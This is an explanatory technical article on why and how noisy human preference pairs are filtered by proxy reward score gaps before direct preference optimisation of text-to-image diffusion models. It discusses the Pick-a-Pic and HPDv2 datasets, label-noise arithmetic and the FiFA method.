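# Filtering noisy human preference data before direct preference optimisation of text-to-image diffusion models

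## Preference pairs, diffusion models and direct preference optimisation

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time. The best-known open models belong to the Stable Diffusion family, and most experiments on preference data use Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Their first training, on images and captions from the web, teaches them to produce plausible pictures but not to favour the ones people like, so developers often add a shorter second round of training on human choices.

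That second round uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two images from one prompt, with a human label for the one the person preferred. The preferred image is called the winner and the other the loser. Public datasets hold hundreds of thousands of these pairs, but not all of them are worth the computing time. In many, the two images are about equally good. In others, the label looks doubtful, or the prompt is garbled or offensive. Researchers therefore select the pairs that look most useful before training, typically with the help of a second model that scores images. How much this filtering can achieve depends on how a single pair, good or bad, affects the diffusion model during training.

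### How a diffusion model learns to make an image

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling images. The recipe takes an image x₀ from the training set, draws Gaussian noise ε of the same size (independent random values from a bell curve) and mixes the two:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε

The timestep t runs from 0 to T, where T is usually between a hundred and a thousand. As t increases, aₜ falls towards 0 and bₜ rises towards 1, so the image is slightly grainy at small t and almost pure noise at t = T. The network takes the mixture xₜ, the timestep and the prompt, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, ‖ε − ε̂‖², averaged over many images, timesteps and draws of noise. This loss is a simplified form of a bound on the likelihood of the data. According to *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026), the simplified form avoids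 underweighting the early diffusion steps.

Subtracting bₜ·ε̂ from xₜ and dividing by aₜ gives an estimate of the clean image x₀, which is poor at high noise levels and nearly right at low ones. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats two steps. It uses the network's ε̂ to estimate the clean image, then mixes that estimate with a smaller amount of noise. Coarse structure forms early in this process and fine detail forms late. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the widely used DDIM sampler as recombining the estimated clean image and the estimated noise in the proportions of the next, less noisy timestep.

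The prompt steers denoising through a text encoder, which converts the words into vectors that the network takes as input at every step. Samplers usually strengthen this steering with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then amplifies the difference by an amount set by the guidance scale. The scale matters to preference data because two images from the same model and prompt can look noticeably different at different scales.

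### How people's choices become data

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application that let anyone generate images for free and recorded which ones they preferred. A user typed a prompt, then clicked the better of two images or declared a tie. The application kept replacing the rejected image with a new one until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, the team also tried showing four images at once, and two images without the option of a tie, but two images with ties gave better agreement between raters and kept users more engaged.

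The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of SD1.5) and variants of SDXL, at a range of guidance scales. The users were unpaid and judged images they had requested themselves. Kirstain and colleagues consider this the dataset's main advantage, since a hired annotator cannot know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. The drawback is looser control over the annotation. The application required a Gmail or Discord login and capped interactions per user, and the researchers banned people who clicked implausibly fast, but they concede that some users may still have judged carelessly.

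The enlarged second release, Pick-a-Pic v2, has become the standard training set. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) gives its size as 959,040 preference pairs. Removing ties, which make up about 11 per cent of the set, leaves 851,293 pairs. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that these cover 58,960 prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt. Many pairs share an image because the winner of one round stays on the screen for the next. The full set therefore contains only 1,029,802 distinct combinations of text and image, compared with about 1.9 million if every pair had two new images.

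For the Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2), described in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead hired 57 contractors: 50 labellers and seven quality checkers. The contractors followed written guidelines on weighing an image's match to the prompt against its visual quality. Some prompts are captions of real photographs, from the COCO Captions dataset. The others come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users. ChatGPT first rewrote each of these as one plain sentence, without the style words and artists' names that users often add.

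For the training part of HPDv2, one annotator ranked four images for the same prompt, from different models or, in some groups, with a real photograph among them. A ranking of four images yields six pairs, so the 107,515 groups give 645,090 preference pairs. The test part has 400 larger groups, and ten annotators ranked each, which adds 153,000 comparisons and brings the total to 798,090. (The paper's abstract speaks of 433,760 pairs of images. The group sizes add up to exactly that number of single images, so the figure counts images.)

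In both datasets, one person normally judges each training pair once. This weakness matters a good deal for filtering, because the label alone doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed or how close the decision was.

### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives every image x a score r(c, x) for its prompt c, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

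P(A beats B) = σ( r(c, A) − r(c, B) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each image a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities.

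A proxy reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs and then stands in for human judgement. For a pair with winner w and loser l, its training loss is

−log σ( r(c, w) − r(c, l) )

which is small when the network already scores the winner well above the loser. As Lai and colleagues show, the slope of this loss with respect to the gap is σ(gap) − 1. Each training step therefore widens the gap in the winner's favour, by a lot if the network had the pair the wrong way round and by very little if it already agreed with the label. Wrong labels get the same treatment, which is unfortunate. The better the network has learned to score, the harder a mislabelled pair pulls against what it has learned.

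PickScore is a simple scoring model. Kirstain and colleagues built it from CLIP, an existing model that converts images and texts into vectors in one shared space. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, multiplied by a learned constant. They trained it on 583,747 examples from an early version of Pick-a-Pic, with equal probabilities for the two images as the target for ties and less weight on examples whose prompt occurred often. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Tuning a large diffusion model takes far more computation, so it is practical for a filter to score every pair in a dataset.

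### The same scores as filters and as yardsticks

Five automatic scores recur in this research. Kirstain and colleagues tested four of them on held-out Pick-a-Pic choices, and Wu and colleagues tested all five on the HPDv2 test set. The ImageReward score is based on annotations collected for *ImageReward* (2023), in which annotators rated images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them.

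| Score | What it is | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic (%) | Accuracy on HPDv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP, fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic choices | 70.5 | 79.8 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned on HPDv2 choices | not tested | 83.3 |
| ImageReward | Reward model from 136,892 compared pairs across 8,878 prompts | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| CLIP score | Similarity of image and prompt, with no training on preferences | 60.8 | 65.1 |
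| LAION aesthetic score | Predictor of human ratings of visual appeal, blind to the prompt | 56.8 | 76.8 |

The two columns need different baselines. On Pick-a-Pic, where the scoring rule gives half points for some ties, random guessing reaches 56.8 per cent and human experts predicting the original user's choice reached 68.0 per cent. On HPDv2, one annotator agreed with another 78.1 per cent of the time. PickScore and HPSv2 thus do about as well as an individual person at predicting someone else's choice, which makes them useful but not nearly reliable enough to overrule the label in every case. The aesthetic score is no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic but does reasonably well on HPDv2, probably because HPDv2 compares images from models of very unequal quality, where a judge can often pick the winner without reading the prompt.

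Researchers use these scores both to filter pairs before training and to evaluate the tuned model afterwards. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, select pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore and then report PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, report all five scores. A diffusion model trained on pairs selected with PickScore may improve on PickScore partly by learning that score's biases. Improvement on a score not used for selection, or in human judgements, is therefore stronger evidence.

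Researchers evaluate a model by generating images for a fixed list of prompts. The common lists are the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the 1,632 prompts of PartiPrompts, which cover a wide range of subjects and difficulties, and the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark, which are split equally among animation, concept art, paintings and photographs. GenEval measures only how well images follow their prompts, regardless of visual appeal. Its prompts specify objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector checks whether the image contains them.

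### From a reward model to Diffusion-DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use preference pairs, first trains a reward model, then adjusts the generator so that the new images it produces score higher. Lai and colleagues list the drawbacks: every update needs fresh samples, several large networks must be held in memory at once, training is unstable, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a simpler method for language models that trains on the pairs directly.

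The shortcut begins with the goal that reinforcement learning pursues. The tuned model p should earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model p_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it was before tuning. A constant β sets the price of straying. For any reward r, mathematicians can write down the ideal compromise exactly (the prompt is left out here to keep the notation short):

p(x) = p_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

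where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) + β · log Z

Every tuned model therefore implies a reward, which is high for images that tuning has made more probable. When this reward is substituted into the Bradley-Terry loss, the intractable term Z cancels between winner and loser. The resulting loss depends only on the model's probabilities before and after tuning, so no separate reward model is needed.

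DPO needs the probability of a finished image, which a diffusion model can't compute efficiently. Many denoising paths could end in the same image, and the exact probability includes the contributions of all of them. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) avoids this calculation in four steps.

1. It assigns the reward to the whole path from noise to image. The probability of a path is a product of one-step probabilities, so the log-ratio between model and reference becomes a sum over the T steps.
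2. The dataset contains finished images and no paths. Sampling the paths by which the model could have reached a given image is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes the forward process and simply adds noise to the image.
3. It replaces the sum over T steps by one random timestep, multiplied by T. Since −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the new loss is on average at least as large as the old one, and training pushes down this upper bound.
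4. Each denoising step has a Gaussian distribution, and the log-ratio of two Gaussians with equal spread is a difference of squared errors. Those are the noise-prediction errors that the network learned to minimise in its first training.

*Linear-DPO* (2026) carries the same derivation over to flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models. For ordinary diffusion models the result, in the form that *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) gives, comes down to four numbers per pair:

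loss = −log σ( −k · [ (Mw − Rw) − (Ml − Rl) ] )

The factor k is the product of β, T and a timestep weight that most implementations hold constant. The four numbers are squared denoising errors at the same timestep.

- Mw is the error of the model in training on the noised winner. Lowering it lowers the loss.
- Rw is the error of the frozen reference model on the same noised winner. It never changes for a given draw of noise, and serves as a baseline for how hard that image is to denoise.
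- Ml is the error of the model in training on the noised loser. Here the sign flips, and raising the error lowers the loss.
- Rl is the reference model's error on the noised loser, again a fixed baseline.

Kang and colleagues call Rw − Mw the winner's implicit reward at that timestep, and define the loser's in the same way, which makes the loss a Bradley-Terry loss on implicit rewards. When they sampled 500 pairs in each of ten timestep ranges, the size of these rewards varied widely across the ranges and was smallest in the early, high-noise part of generation, where an image gets its overall structure. How much the model learns from a pair therefore depends on which timestep is drawn. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while the model gets worse at denoising the winner, provided it gets even worse at denoising the loser.

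### One pair, with the right label and the wrong one

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.1001 on the winner and 0.1200 on the loser, and that after some training the model has errors of 0.1000 and 0.1201. The winner's term is −0.0001 and the loser's is +0.0001, so the square bracket comes to −0.0002. That looks negligible, but the scale factor is large. Yang and colleagues set β to 5,000, and with 5,000 as the whole factor k the input to the sigmoid, the logit, is

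−5,000 × (−0.0002) = 1

The model's implicit rewards give the labelled winner a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. The gradient is weighted by one minus that probability, or 0.27. The training step lowers the error on the winner and raises it on the loser.

If the label is swapped and nothing else changes, the bracket becomes +0.0002, the logit −1 and the loss about 1.31. The gradient reverses direction, so the step now raises the error on the original winner and lowers it on the other image. The gradient's weight is 0.73, nearly three times its weight under the correct label, so at this point it takes almost three correctly labelled copies of the pair to offset one mislabelled copy.

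At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every bracket is zero, every loss is log 2 (about 0.69) and every pair has the same weight of 0.5. A near-tie counts as much as an obvious choice because the loss accounts for which image won but not how clearly it won.

Filtering supplies some of that missing information by removing pairs after people have labelled them and before training begins. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, ranks the candidate pairs with PickScore and keeps only 5,000 from each source dataset.

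## Why large and noisy preference datasets slow training

Keeping 5,000 pairs out of several hundred thousand makes sense only if the discarded pairs take a lot of compute to train on or the model learns very little from them. Both are true to some extent. The compute depends on the diffusion model and its loss, so perfect labels would not reduce it. How much the model learns from a pair depends on the label and the two images, and is harder to measure and much more disputed.

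### The cost of one pair

Calculating the four errors in the Diffusion-DPO loss takes four forward passes through a large network, because the model in training and the frozen reference model each process both noised images. The model in training also needs a backward pass per image to calculate how its weights should change, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that rule of thumb, a preference pair takes as much computation as about eight forward passes, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning on one captioned image.

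All this work covers a single timestep. Layout and fine detail form at different noise levels, so training has to cover many timesteps, which Yang and colleagues say accounts for part of the long training time. A developer also cannot compute the reference model's errors once and store them, because the timestep and noise are new each time training uses an image pair.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduces a faster method called Latent Preference Optimization, reports that Diffusion-DPO training takes 240 A100 GPU-hours for SD1.5 and 2,560 for SDXL. On eight A100s, that is 30 hours for SD1.5 and more than 13 days for SDXL. Pick-a-Pic v2 has 851,293 pairs, so training averages about one GPU-second per pair for SD1.5 and eleven for SDXL.

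Total computation is the number of updates times the computation per update, so a smaller dataset doesn't lower these figures by itself. A developer can cycle through 5,000 pairs for as many updates as 850,000. Filtering saves computation only if the model improves as much in fewer updates, so the average pair has to improve the model more.

### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose that a correctly labelled pair pushes the model one unit in a useful direction, and that a flipped label pushes it one unit back. If each label is wrong with probability p, the average push is

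(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−1) = 1 − 2p

With p = 0.12, 88 of every 100 pairs move training in the right direction and 12 move it in the wrong direction, for a net gain of 76 pairs. With p = 0.45, the net gain is only 10.

The pushes also vary for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as the diffusion timestep and noise. Averaging over n pairs shrinks this random variation in proportion to 1/√n. For the useful push to stand out equally well, (1 − 2p) · √n must stay constant, so the number of pairs must grow as 1/(1 − 2p)². That factor is 1.73 for p = 0.12 and 100 for p = 0.45, so the noisier dataset needs about 58 times as many pairs to give an equally clear direction.

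| Chance p of a wrong label | Net push, 1 − 2p | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels | How often two such judges would agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | 63 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 11 | 55 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 100 | 51 |

The last column assumes that two people judge independently and have the same chance of error. It lets readers compare the arithmetic with measured agreement.

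The calculation assumes that every pair has the same p and the same useful push, and that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, because 34.9 per cent of the examples in Pick-a-Pic have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times, as Wu and colleagues point out. The chance of a flip also varies from pair to pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues build that variation into a version of DPO for language models in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Using one p for both directions of error seems a smaller simplification, because *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* shows that training can effectively treat noise as symmetric even when one direction of error is more common.

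The ratio of 58 is probably too low because the arithmetic makes two further assumptions. It gives right and wrong labels equal weight, which is true only at the start of training. After that, a wrong label has more weight than a right one, as the worked example with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 showed. It also assumes that timesteps and noise cause nearly all the random variation. If flipped labels were the only source, the ratio would be about 135.

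By the same arithmetic, a smaller dataset can beat a larger one that contains it. Take 1,000 pairs, of which 800 have p = 0.45 and 200 have p = 0.12. The 800 doubtful pairs contribute a net push of 80 and the 200 better ones contribute 152. Random variation grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so the ratio of net push to variation is 232/√1000, or 7.3, for the full set and 152/√200, or 10.7, for the 200 better pairs alone. The smaller set gives a clearer direction with a fifth of the computation. But if the doubtful pairs had p = 0.35, the full set's ratio would be 12.4 and dropping them would be a mistake, so the benefit of filtering depends largely on how close the discarded labels are to random.

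### Near-ties, mistakes and taste

A p of 0.45 is most likely when the two images are nearly tied. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong when the better image leads by only 0.2 points, and a 12 per cent chance when it leads by 2. Yang and colleagues scored Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore and found that most pairs had small preference margins. In one of their examples, with a prompt about a cat knight, only one image in the large-margin pair shows a cat. Small-margin pairs usually differ only in style, and a different annotator could easily choose the other image. Yang and colleagues' slides list ties and flipped pairs as the two kinds of noise that slow convergence.

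A small margin doesn't prove that a pair is a near-tie, though. PickScore also gives two images similar scores when they differ in a way it can't detect, perhaps a miscounted object, and the person who chose between them may have had no doubt.

Mistakes such as clicking on the wrong image are harder to count, because one judgement per pair isn't enough to tell a slip from a considered choice. Wu and colleagues tried to limit such slips in HPDv2. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images as a test, quality checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the tasks, and 61 per cent of the candidates got the job. There was no fixed pass mark, and the team was willing to hire someone who often disagreed with the checkers but could explain why.

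That policy makes sense because people differ in taste. One person cares most about mood, another about whether every object in the prompt is there. Neither is wrong, but a model trained on both gets labels that partly cancel. Filtering out such disagreement makes training cleaner, but probably also fits the model to majority taste.

The HPDv2 test set gives the best measure of how much people disagree. Two annotators agree 78.1 per cent of the time on average, which is close to the table's row for p = 0.12, but agreement varies widely with the source of the images. It is 61.6 per cent when both images come from weak older generators (FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP), and 93.1 per cent when one comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model. In general, Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed less when the models were of similar quality.

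The average overstates agreement in the training data. Five of the nine image generators, including GLIDE, appear only in the test part. The training part uses the other four and real photographs, and when both images come from these training sources, agreement is only 62.1 to 71.0 per cent. By the reasoning behind the table, this means that p is between about 0.25 and 0.18, and that training needs between 4.1 and 2.4 times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. Such averages can combine obvious choices with random ones, but they don't suggest that the typical label is anywhere near p = 0.45.

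For Pick-a-Pic, the closest figure to p is the 68.0 per cent accuracy of human experts at predicting the original user's choice. The experts were friends and colleagues of Kirstain et al. Their accuracy includes half points for ties, so it doesn't convert neatly into a p. They also had to guess what the user wanted, and a label can be right for that user even if nobody else could have predicted it.

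### When the winner is worse at something

The preferred image in a pair can also be worse in one respect. For instance, it may have richer detail but leave out something the prompt asked for. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* looks for such cases in Pick-a-Pic v1, which has 511,840 pairs without ties. Nearly half of the winners have a lower LAION aesthetic score than the loser, about 40 per cent have a lower CLIP score, and over 70 per cent are lower on at least one of the two.

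*ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, the CLIP score and the LAION aesthetic score to Pick-a-Pic v2, and reports that all five rank the two images the same way in only 20.79 per cent of pairs. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same percentage (176,999 of 851,293 pairs), but counts only pairs where all five scores also agree with the human label. Both descriptions can be correct only if the five scores never unanimously contradict a label, which is hard to believe. The two papers share authors and may well be using the same count, and the stricter definition is probably the right one. If so, the five scores agree with each other in somewhat more than a fifth of pairs.

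Liu and colleagues argue that using a single label for a preference that depends on several qualities harms training, because it produces conflicting gradients. They consider one quality at a time, such as composition. The ideal update for composition would favour the better-composed image in each pair. The actual update favours the labelled winner, so it points in the opposite direction when the winner has the worse composition.

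Let a be the share of pairs in which the winner is better composed and c the share in which it is worse, and let m_a and m_c be the average strength of the push in each group. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the push along the ideal direction is at least

a · c · (m_a + m_c)²

This is the difference between the two group averages, one positive and one negative, and it is above zero whenever both kinds of pair exist. They conclude that the model keeps reversing direction, undoing the previous step's gains, and ends up with a poorer solution.

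The flipped-label arithmetic also applies here, with c in place of p. If 40 per cent of winners have the lower CLIP score, and the pushes are equally strong both ways, the net push towards a higher CLIP score is a fifth of its full strength. The dataset then needs 25 times as many pairs to give as clear a training signal for that quality as a dataset without conflicts. For the aesthetic score, c is close to a half, so the net push almost disappears.

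The bound is sound, but it doesn't fully establish the conclusion. Updates from different examples vary in any training on random batches, and averaging over a batch removes much of this variance. Yang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 pairs when they trained SD1.5 on the full data.

If the aim is to learn overall preference, a pair whose winner is worse on one quality can still be useful. Someone who picks a beautiful image with a missing object over a dull but complete one shows which quality matters more to them. A pair whose winner is better in every way doesn't show this, because it would get the same label however the person weighed the qualities. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* therefore keeps the conflicting pairs and gives the model a separate win, loss or tie for the human label and for each of four automatic scores.

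### How much of the disagreement is error?

It would be easy to read the 20.79 per cent as meaning that almost four labels in five are unreliable. The accuracy of the scores rules that reading out. Take their accuracies on HPDv2. If every human label were correct and the five scores made their mistakes independently, they would all side with the label in

0.798 × 0.833 × 0.740 × 0.651 × 0.768 ≈ 0.25

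or about 25 per cent of pairs. Real scores share some of their mistakes, partly because several of them build on CLIP, and this would raise the figure. They are also less accurate on Pick-a-Pic, which would lower it. Either way, five imperfect judges can fall to a unanimous share of around a fifth without a single wrong label.

The two scores least related to Pick-a-Pic choices seem to cause most of the conflicts. In v1, the aesthetic and CLIP scores both favour the winner in fewer than 30 per cent of pairs. If v2 is similar, the other three models lower that share by only about nine more percentage points, to 20.79 per cent. The aesthetic score predicts these choices no better than chance, and a score unrelated to the label will contradict it about half the time, however good the label is. Tossing two coins for every pair would produce at least one "conflict" in 75 per cent of them, close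 to the figure of over 70 per cent for the aesthetic and CLIP scores. Pick-a-Pic users may not care much about looks, or the aesthetic predictor may misjudge what they find attractive, and the conflict rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Asking people about one quality at a time doesn't eliminate disagreement. Li and colleagues built a dataset with separate categories, such as aesthetics, composition and match to the prompt, and had 18 annotators judge a sample of its images and videos with separate instructions for each category. Their paper reports two figures for how often an individual agreed with the majority, 87.2 and 74.7 per cent, without explaining the difference. Even at the higher figure, about one judgement in eight went against the majority. Some of the disagreement in Pick-a-Pic must therefore also come from something other than combining several qualities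 into one label.

Yang and colleagues tested the case against near-ties more directly. Of the subsets they compared when tuning SD1.5, the one with small margins gave the worst result, although they used PickScore both to select the pairs and to evaluate the outcome. However, in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found with language models that small-margin pairs still contain useful signal if the training objective suits them, even though they can destabilise training under preference losses like DPO.

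## Selecting pairs by the score gap of a proxy reward model

To remove near-ties, a filter has to estimate how much the two images in each pair differ in quality. The usual method does this with a proxy reward model, in four steps.

1. Score both images of every pair for their shared prompt.
2. Subtract one score from the other to get the gap.
3. Sort the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest.
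4. Keep pairs from the top of the list until the training budget is full, and discard the rest.

Scoring adds little to the cost, since about a million scores cover all of Pick-a-Pic v2.

FiFA, Yang and colleagues' filtering method, ranks pairs mainly by the score gap, but also by prompt quality and prompt diversity. They calculate the gap with PickScore for Pick-a-Pic v2 and with HPSv2 for HPDv2. Each proxy was trained on labels from the dataset it filters, so its scores probably match those labels a little more often than they would match new ones.

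A simpler rule is to keep the pairs whose winners have the highest scores. Yang and colleagues tried this with SD1.5, and it did worse than FiFA, probably because a high-scoring winner can be paired with a loser that scores just as high, which makes the pair a near-tie.

### Gaps as probabilities

Papers usually report PickScore multiplied by 100, which puts typical images at a little over 20. On this scale, one point is one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula. (Yang and colleagues divide the raw scores by 0.01 to get probabilities, which is equivalent.) A gap of 0.2 points therefore gives the higher-scoring image a 55 per cent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 points an 88 per cent chance.

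A wide gap between two images' PickScores suggests a stable label. PickScore is trained on many people's choices, so a wide gap indicates that people usually prefer images like the higher-scoring one, and another person would probably choose the same way.

These percentages are only as reliable as the proxy. PickScore can also produce a wide gap for a bad reason, such as a bias towards a certain style, and we can't tell from the gap alone whether this has happened.

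### What the absolute value does

FiFA's preference margin is the absolute difference between the two images' scores, so it doesn't depend on which image the person chose. If someone preferred an image with a PickScore of 20.1 to one with 22.3, the margin would be 2.2, the same as if they had chosen the other image.

| Winner's score | Loser's score | Preference margin | Signed margin | Chance of this label, according to the proxy (%) |
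|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.3 | 20.1 | 2.2 | +2.2 | 90 |
| 21.3 | 21.1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 55 |
| 20.1 | 22.3 | 2.2 | −2.2 | 10 |

The first and third pairs tie for first when ranked by preference margin, but ranking by signed margin puts the third pair last, below the near-tie. Both the definition and the pseudocode in Yang and colleagues' paper use the absolute value, and neither includes a step that drops or relabels contradicted pairs. Unless their code differs from the pseudocode, FiFA trains on the third pair with the human label unchanged.

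Yang and colleagues want the filter to remove pairs whose labels could easily flip. A wide absolute margin identifies pairs on which most people should agree, but a pair can have a wide margin even if its label in the dataset is the opposite of the one most people would give.

This matters less when the selected gaps are wider. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities are right, the proxy contradicts 12 per cent of labels at a gap of 2 points, 5 per cent at 3 and 2 per cent at 4. Among 5,000 selected pairs with a gap of 2, it would contradict about 600 labels. If all 600 were wrong, the arithmetic for flipped labels would make the 5,000 pairs worth about 2,900 correctly labelled ones. Dropping the 600 would leave 4,400 correct pairs.

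Training on a small set also repeats any labelling errors more often. Yang and colleagues train SD1.5 for 1,000 updates of 128 pairs each, so with 5,000 pairs, each pair is used about 26 times.

However, filtering by the signed margin can also remove useful labels. Some of those 600 people may have had a good reason for their choice, perhaps because the lower-scoring image had the right number of dogs in it. In such pairs, the human label adds information that PickScore has missed. Removing them brings the training data closer to PickScore's ranking, and if PickScore is also the evaluation metric, the damage won't show in the results. Others of the 600 may have unusual taste, since a probability of 88 per cent still leaves a minority who prefer the other image.

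Yang and colleagues don't compare the two margins, so it is still unclear which works better. The signed margin seems safer when most contradictions between the human labels and the proxy are annotator mistakes, while the absolute margin seems safer when the proxy is weak on the qualities that matter.

### The argument from G-optimal design

Yang and colleagues use G-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, to justify selecting pairs with wide score gaps. When a researcher can make only a limited number of measurements, this method selects those that minimise the worst prediction error.

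Their theorem assumes a linear reward. A list of d numerical features describes each image and its prompt, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features plus random noise. The weights are unknown, and the measurements serve to estimate them. For pair i, let φᵢ be the winner's features minus the loser's. A design assigns each pair a share πᵢ of the measurements, and together these shares produce the matrix

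V = Σ πᵢ · φᵢφᵢᵀ

This matrix records how well the measurements cover each direction in feature space. The worst-case uncertainty is then

g = max φᵢᵀ V⁻¹ φᵢ

where the maximum is over all pairs. If the researcher measures pair i about 2 · πᵢ · g · log(1/δ) / ε² times, the error in predicting that pair's reward difference stays below ε with probability 1 − δ. A smaller g means fewer measurements for the same accuracy. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a classic result that Yang and colleagues also use, puts the smallest possible g at d, the number of features.

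With a single feature, the information in a measurement grows with the square of the feature difference. A pair with a difference of 2 gives as much information as 100 pairs with a difference of 0.2, because the signal is ten times as large and the noise is the same. With two features, such as brightness and object count, the direction of the difference also matters. Pairs that differ only in brightness give no information about the weight on object count, however large the differences are. A good design therefore needs large feature differences in many directions, which is also Yang and colleagues' theoretical reason for valuing diversity.

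The step from feature differences to reward gaps is weaker. A wide reward gap requires some difference in the features, but two images can also differ greatly in ways that cancel out or don't affect the reward. Measuring such a pair would still help to estimate the weights, yet ranking by gap puts it at the bottom. Yang and colleagues reply that accuracy matters most in the direction in which the reward increases, and that wide gaps add information there. That is plausible, but accuracy in that direction is a different goal from minimising the worst error, and they offer the argument as an expectation, not as part of the theorem.

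The theorem also assumes that each measurement returns a number, but a preference label records only which image won. When one image is almost certain to win, the label adds little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one label is the squared feature difference multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the better image wins. The table shows this quantity for a single feature with a true weight of 1, so the feature difference equals the score gap.

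| Gap | Chance that the better image wins (%) | Information in a numerical measurement (gap 0.2 = 1) | Information in a win-or-loss label (gap 0.2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 73 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| 4 | 98 | 400 | 29 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 900 | 9 |

For labels, the information peaks at a score gap of about 2.4 and then falls. Near-ties still provide little information, but the pairs with the widest gaps are no longer the most informative.

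The theorem's setting is also very different from Diffusion-DPO. The theorem covers estimating a few weights by least squares, whereas Diffusion-DPO adjusts a large network by gradient steps at random timesteps, with the aim of producing better images rather than accurate reward predictions. FiFA also doesn't calculate a G-optimal design, because it scores each pair separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The theorem makes it reasonable to prefer wide, varied gaps, but it doesn't prove anything about the images a tuned model will produce.

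### Removing the widest gaps, and changing the proxy

To test whether the pairs with the widest score gaps are necessary, Yang and colleagues removed the 10 per cent with the widest gaps and ran FiFA on the rest. Performance dropped significantly compared with ordinary FiFA. They conclude that clear, confident pairs are essential for rapid improvement, particularly early in training.

A tenth of Pick-a-Pic v2 is about 85,000 pairs, 17 times the 5,000 that FiFA keeps, so the test probably replaced most of the usual selection. It is good evidence that pairs from below the top tenth are a poor substitute, but it can't show whether pairs with the very widest gaps, where labels might start to carry less information, are better than pairs with slightly narrower ones. The test also used PickScore both to identify the widest gaps and to measure the loss from removing them.

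Yang and colleagues also tested FiFA with ImageReward in place of PickScore. FiFA again raised the score faster than random selection or the full dataset, which they take as evidence that the method doesn't depend on one particular reward model. The method does work with a different proxy, but ImageReward was used both to calculate the gaps and to evaluate the results, so the result shows that selecting with a given score improves that score. Selecting with one proxy and evaluating with another is a stricter test, and the evidence from it is mixed. On HPDv2, selecting with HPSv2 gave higher HPSv2 scores than training on the full dataset, but not higher PickScore scores.

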